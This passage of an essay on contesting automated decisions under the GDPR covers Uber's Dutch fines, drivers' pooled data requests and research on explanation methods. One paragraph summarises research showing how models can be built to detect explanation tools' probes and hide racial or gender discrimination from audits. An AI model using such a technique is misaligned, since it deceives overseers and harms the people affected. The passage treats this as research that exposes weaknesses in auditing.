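| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers properly |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data outside the EU |
| 17 August 2026 | €824.99 million | Automated deactivation of drivers' accounts |

The smallest fine is the most closely connected to access requests. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that Uber had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to get their data. Uber had also failed to say how long it kept the data or which countries outside Europe it shared them with.

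The August 2026 fine was mainly for unlawful decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article 22 and had also told drivers too little about these decisions, in breach of Article 13. A better explanation would have fixed only the second violation, because drivers would still have lost their income to decisions that no human had reviewed.

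Uber disputes much of this. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions and covers a single year. But Uber has a point that the fine does not measure how many drivers suffered or how badly, because the authority calculated it from Uber's turnover in 2025.

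Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final judgment by October 2026. Earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The authority says Uber has stopped the violations, which benefits its current drivers. The drivers who lost income have so far received nothing from the fine. Six years after the complaint, PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

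### What drivers learned by pooling their data

Combining replies to access requests can also reveal patterns that no single reply shows. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes access requests for gig workers. They combined Uber's replies to 258 drivers in the United Kingdom, which kept the right of access after leaving the EU. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

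The drivers wanted to know what had happened to their pay since early 2023, when Uber began to introduce "dynamic pricing" in the UK. Before then, Uber based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. Afterwards, its software set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber removed the fares from drivers' weekly reports and forbade drivers to ask passengers what they had paid, but it still included the fares in its replies to access requests.

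An ordinary driver could not have made much use of these replies. Each contained 40 to 45 files, and no identifier linked a trip to its payment, so the researchers had to match the two by timestamp. About a year of fares was missing because Uber had changed what one data field recorded. Drivers and organisers helped interpret the files and decide what to measure. At one session, for instance, most of the 15 drivers valued a graph showing hourly pay with and without the time they spent waiting for a job, which Uber does not count as work.

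Adjusted for inflation, average hourly pay including waiting time fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Excluding waiting time, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Among the 114 drivers with data for every month of both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

The researchers confirmed Uber's claim that its average share of the fare was still 25%. But its median share had risen to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. The average can stay the same while the median rises because Uber takes very little, or loses money, on other trips. If it keeps 30% of two fares and 15% of a third, the average is 25% and the median is 30%. Uber's share was also highest on the most expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute. Uber now shows drivers its average share for each week,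 which would not reveal this pattern.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers could still rely on their experience. They trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips accounted for about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 trips did worse for 2023 than guessing the average. But a model trained on 2023 trips accounted for 89% of the variation in 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern, provided that Uber doesn't change it again.

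The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who join such a scheme may be more likely to have had trouble with the company. The researchers also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as an increase in the number of drivers, so the evidence on why hourly pay fell is weaker than the evidence on how Uber divided the fares.

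The drivers worked out the software's effects from the records they received, which didn't explain how it sets a price. Their analysis resembled the group-level comparison that Kaminski and Malgieri want controllers to publish themselves. For a dispute about pay, it was probably more useful than an explanation of one fare. Other groups have tried the same approach, including OpenSCHUFA, which looked for biases in SCHUFA's credit scores. The Commission's proposed limits on access requests could make this approach harder.

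In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange's international arm took the dispute over pay to court with a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The article puts the UK drivers' claimed loss at £5,300 a year. The action alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work through solely automated decisions and unlawfully trained its algorithm on drivers' past data. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

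## Tests of whether explanations and public tools help people challenge decisions

A refused applicant who receives an explanation still has to decide whether to believe it. The company chose what to disclose, and the applicant usually can't inspect the model. Computer scientists have tested how reliable common explanation methods are in that situation, and most of their results are discouraging.

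### Explanations that disagree or mislead

LIME and SHAP both alter a person's data and record how the model's output changes. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. SHAP replaces some of the person's values with values from a reference group and averages the effect of each input over many combinations. Because their procedures differ, the two methods can explain the same decision differently.

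Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American companies, and 21 had often come across disagreements between explanations. They cared more about whether two explanations listed the same main inputs, in the same order and with the same direction of effect, than about the exact numbers. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

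The researchers used these concerns to define measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so if each lists three inputs and two match, agreement is two-thirds. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

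In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person and got four different accounts of which inputs mattered. Like the comparisons with different reference applicants in the loan example, these may all be correct answers to different questions, but the company can choose which answer to send. Bordt and colleagues think this makes such explanations unsuitable whenever the two sides have opposing interests. A developer looking for faults wants the most informative method, but a bank facing a complaint wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and it can get one without lying by choosing a convenient method, setting or reference group.

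Explanations can also be made deliberately misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on American defendants, American communities and German borrowers to build models that decided purely by race or gender. LIME and SHAP test a model with artificial data that often look unlike any real person's. A model can be trained to detect such data and ignore race and gender when it does, so the explanations pointed to harmless inputs. This laboratory demonstration doesn't show that any company has done the same. But Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, consider the risk inherent in every method that explains a finished model from outside. They argue that no such method can certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria.

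Slack's models still discriminated when they processed realistic data, so an examiner who compared actual decisions could have detected the discrimination. This supports another argument by Bordt and colleagues, that anyone with enough access to test an explanation properly could usually test the decisions directly, and would then have little need for the explanation.

### Models simple enough to read

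The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that a separate explanation can never match the model perfectly, because one that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing it is wrong.

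Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts about equally well. Having fewer entries also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error, compared with about 2% of forms with two entries.

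Researchers disagree about how far this extends beyond such cases, and Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate. A readable model also doesn't help applicants who aren't allowed to read it, and the home insurers' customers were probably in that position. Rudin concedes that companies profit from secrecy and sees policy as the only way around this.

People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting errors. Still, a short formula gives a lawyer or regulator something definite to check, which a LIME chart does not. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system.

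### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Even when a company is honest and its explanation is accurate, the explanation may not be the kind of evidence that a challenge needs. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares XAI methods with the requirements of several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors and others who manage someone else's affairs. It concludes that each area requires different properties and that current methods don't fully satisfy any of them, mainly because of shortcomings in correctness and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts assessed XAI explanations. They found shortcomings for anyone trying to understand a decision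 or exercise their rights, and they had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR.

Freiesleben, Meding and König make the point mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). They argue that a loan refusal can be wrong either because the applicant would have repaid the loan or because the applicant's data did not justify a refusal at the level of risk the bank had chosen to accept. They then examine whether common explanations can establish either error.

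A counterfactual explanation might show that another €10 a month would have secured the loan. The applicant may reasonably object that two people who differ by €10 should get the same decision. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval rather than the refusal. LIME has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. That would reveal an inaccurate estimate somewhere near the applicant's data, but the refusal could still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one is weak evidence that a particular person's decision was wrong.

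Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. If the applicant can prove the error and the corrected data lead to approval, the bank should reverse its decision by its own standards. To use this kind of evidence, people need to see their data and rerun the model with the correction, since some errors don't change the result.

People can also challenge a decision with evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The model can't take these as input, so a person has to judge how much weight to give them, and in practice the outcome depends on negotiation.

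The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. A bank could usually have trained many models that fit its data about equally well, and the one it chose was partly an accident. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a bank that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking one that misjudges this applicant. That doesn't mean a refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the 30 approving models may be the mistaken ones. A split like this is a good reason for a human to review the case, but it doesn't show which decision is right.

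Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all of this. Their argument is convincing for a person's own data and for the chance to submit more evidence, which fits the right to express a point of view. It is less convincing for comparisons between models or for access to the model itself. The CJEU has suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result could be enough, which a company can do without letting anyone else use its model. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would be costly and could expose trade secrets, but reply that a company unable to support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

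### When a counterfactual is enough

In discrimination cases, by contrast, a single counterfactual can be powerful. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that they would have been offered an interview if they had been white. The applicant doesn't have to show that they were the best candidate. Huang and Grote also set a lower bar than Freiesleben and colleagues, asking only whether the information reveals a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not whether it is enough to overturn the decision.

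The right counterfactual can be hard to get. Companies mostly generate counterfactuals to advise people on what to change, so they vary factors like income or work experience. But a discrimination claim depends on characteristics people can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. A company could send a true statement about work experience and leave out an equally true one about race.

A model might reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were, so a full check has to test combinations of characteristics. Three characteristics give seven combinations and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value. Changing entries can also miss discrimination through proxies. The loan formula has no entry for migration, so finding that it disadvantages recent migrants by counting years at an address requires comparing groups.

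Huang and Grote therefore suggest that people should be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the model. This would also avoid a computational problem. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is computationally hard for most types of model, and often hard even to approximate. A company that tells an applicant to earn €5,000 more may have missed that €1,000 would be enough. Testing a change the applicant has chosen is much easier because it takes a single run of the model.

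Lawyers disagree about how useful counterfactuals are. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks they might be useful for credit scoring, in line with the CJEU's 2025 ruling. *An uninterpretable right* argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because the law expects causes and justifications that most machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide. Both could be right, since an explanation may satisfy the court's test and still give the applicant few grounds to challenge the decision.

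### Experiments with laypeople

All of this assumes that people understand what they receive. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 236 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation, a second got SHAP scores, and a third got ordinary counterfactuals, which gave one set of changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The fourth group got interval counterfactuals, which gave a range of values for each feature instead of a single figure.

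| Task | Result for interval counterfactuals, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimate the true price, with the AI's prediction in view | Significantly more accurate |
| Estimate the true price and the AI's prediction, with neither in view | No significant difference |
| Choose whether to rely on the AI or on oneself | Relied on the AI significantly more often |
| The same choice with three of the ten features hidden | No significant difference |

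SHAP scores and ordinary counterfactuals made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so they go too far in calling interval explanations clearly superior. No explanation helped participants predict what the AI would do, and applicants need a similar ability to judge whether a correction would have changed the result.

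Greater reliance isn't necessarily good either. The AI was usually better than the participants, so trusting it was mostly sensible, but the researchers didn't vary its accuracy, so the study can't show whether interval explanations would also make people trust a bad model. The participants' only stake in the predictions was a better chance of winning a £50 gift card, and almost all of them had a university degree.

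Röber and colleagues review earlier studies that show a similar gap, in which people fairly consistently call counterfactual explanations useful and satisfying, but tests of their understanding give mixed results. A clear letter may likewise make an applicant feel more fairly treated without making them any better able to challenge the refusal.

An experiment that tests whether people can challenge decisions would need to include some wrong decisions and record which decisions people contest. If an explanation leads people to contest half of the wrong refusals and half of the correct ones, it has encouraged them to complain but hasn't helped them find errors. The house price study didn't measure whether people contested decisions or detected wrong ones.

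### Who can use the tools

LIME and SHAP are free to download, but they work by running a model many times, and a refused applicant has only one result from a model on someone else's computer. The tools also take skill to use. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists didn't understand such tools well and couldn't use them effectively to find faults. A no-code version removes the need to program, but the applicant still needs access to the model.

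| Tool | What it needs | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source or no-code toolkit | Repeated use of the model | Nothing, unless the company grants access |
| Chatbot that rewrites explanations | The company's explanation | A clearer version of what the company disclosed |
| What-if service | The company's agreement to answer queries | Limited access to the system |
| Pooled access requests | Records from many people | Patterns in the outcomes, without the model |
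| Guide to legal rights | Nothing | Help in demanding information |

Outsiders without access to a model can build an imitation of it from its past decisions, but the imitation can mislead them. The news organisation ProPublica built an imitation of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS treated race as a factor even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that an imitation can reproduce a model's predictions while using different inputs, and that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A company could raise the same objection against an applicant who relied on an imitation.

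When a chatbot puts a SHAP chart into plain words, the chatbot can misreport the chart, and the chart can misrepresent the model. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. A test that compares the chatbot's text with the chart can catch only the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot also has only the information the company supplies, so its explanation would still lack anything the company left out.

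Clearer wording still matters, especially for people who can't use a chart. A blind applicant could listen to a written explanation with a screen reader, but not to a bar chart without a text description. Röber and colleagues presented their explanations as sentences, tables or graphics, and intervals still did better than no explanation after they accounted for the format. They did not record whether participants had disabilities, so their results don't show which format would serve disabled people best.

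*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding a plain-language card to each explanation, listing which conclusions the explanation supports and which it doesn't. For a counterfactual, the card could include a warning that a small change in the person's data might have produced quite different advice. The cards would discourage people from basing a complaint on an unstable explanation, but they wouldn't provide new evidence about the decision.

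The what-if service that Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues want comes closest to real access. An applicant could correct a wrong entry, or change only their sex, and see whether they would still be refused. Companies will want to limit the number of queries, because enough answers would let a competitor copy the model. The applicant would also have to trust that the service ran the same model that made the decision. As a useful first check, they could enter their original data and see whether they got the original refusal, but only someone with access to the company's records could confirm that the model was the same.

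Plain-language guides to the law can tell people which article to cite, what a proper answer should contain and where to complain, all without the company's cooperation. A guide alone reveals nothing about the system, but it may achieve more than software because it can direct people to a data protection authority or court. Either can order a company to hand over material that it calls a trade secret, which no toolkit can do. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) recommends designing explanations for people's legal representatives as well as for the people themselves. A lawyer or a drivers' union is more likely than a single applicant to know what to ask for and to notice when the answer is incomplete.
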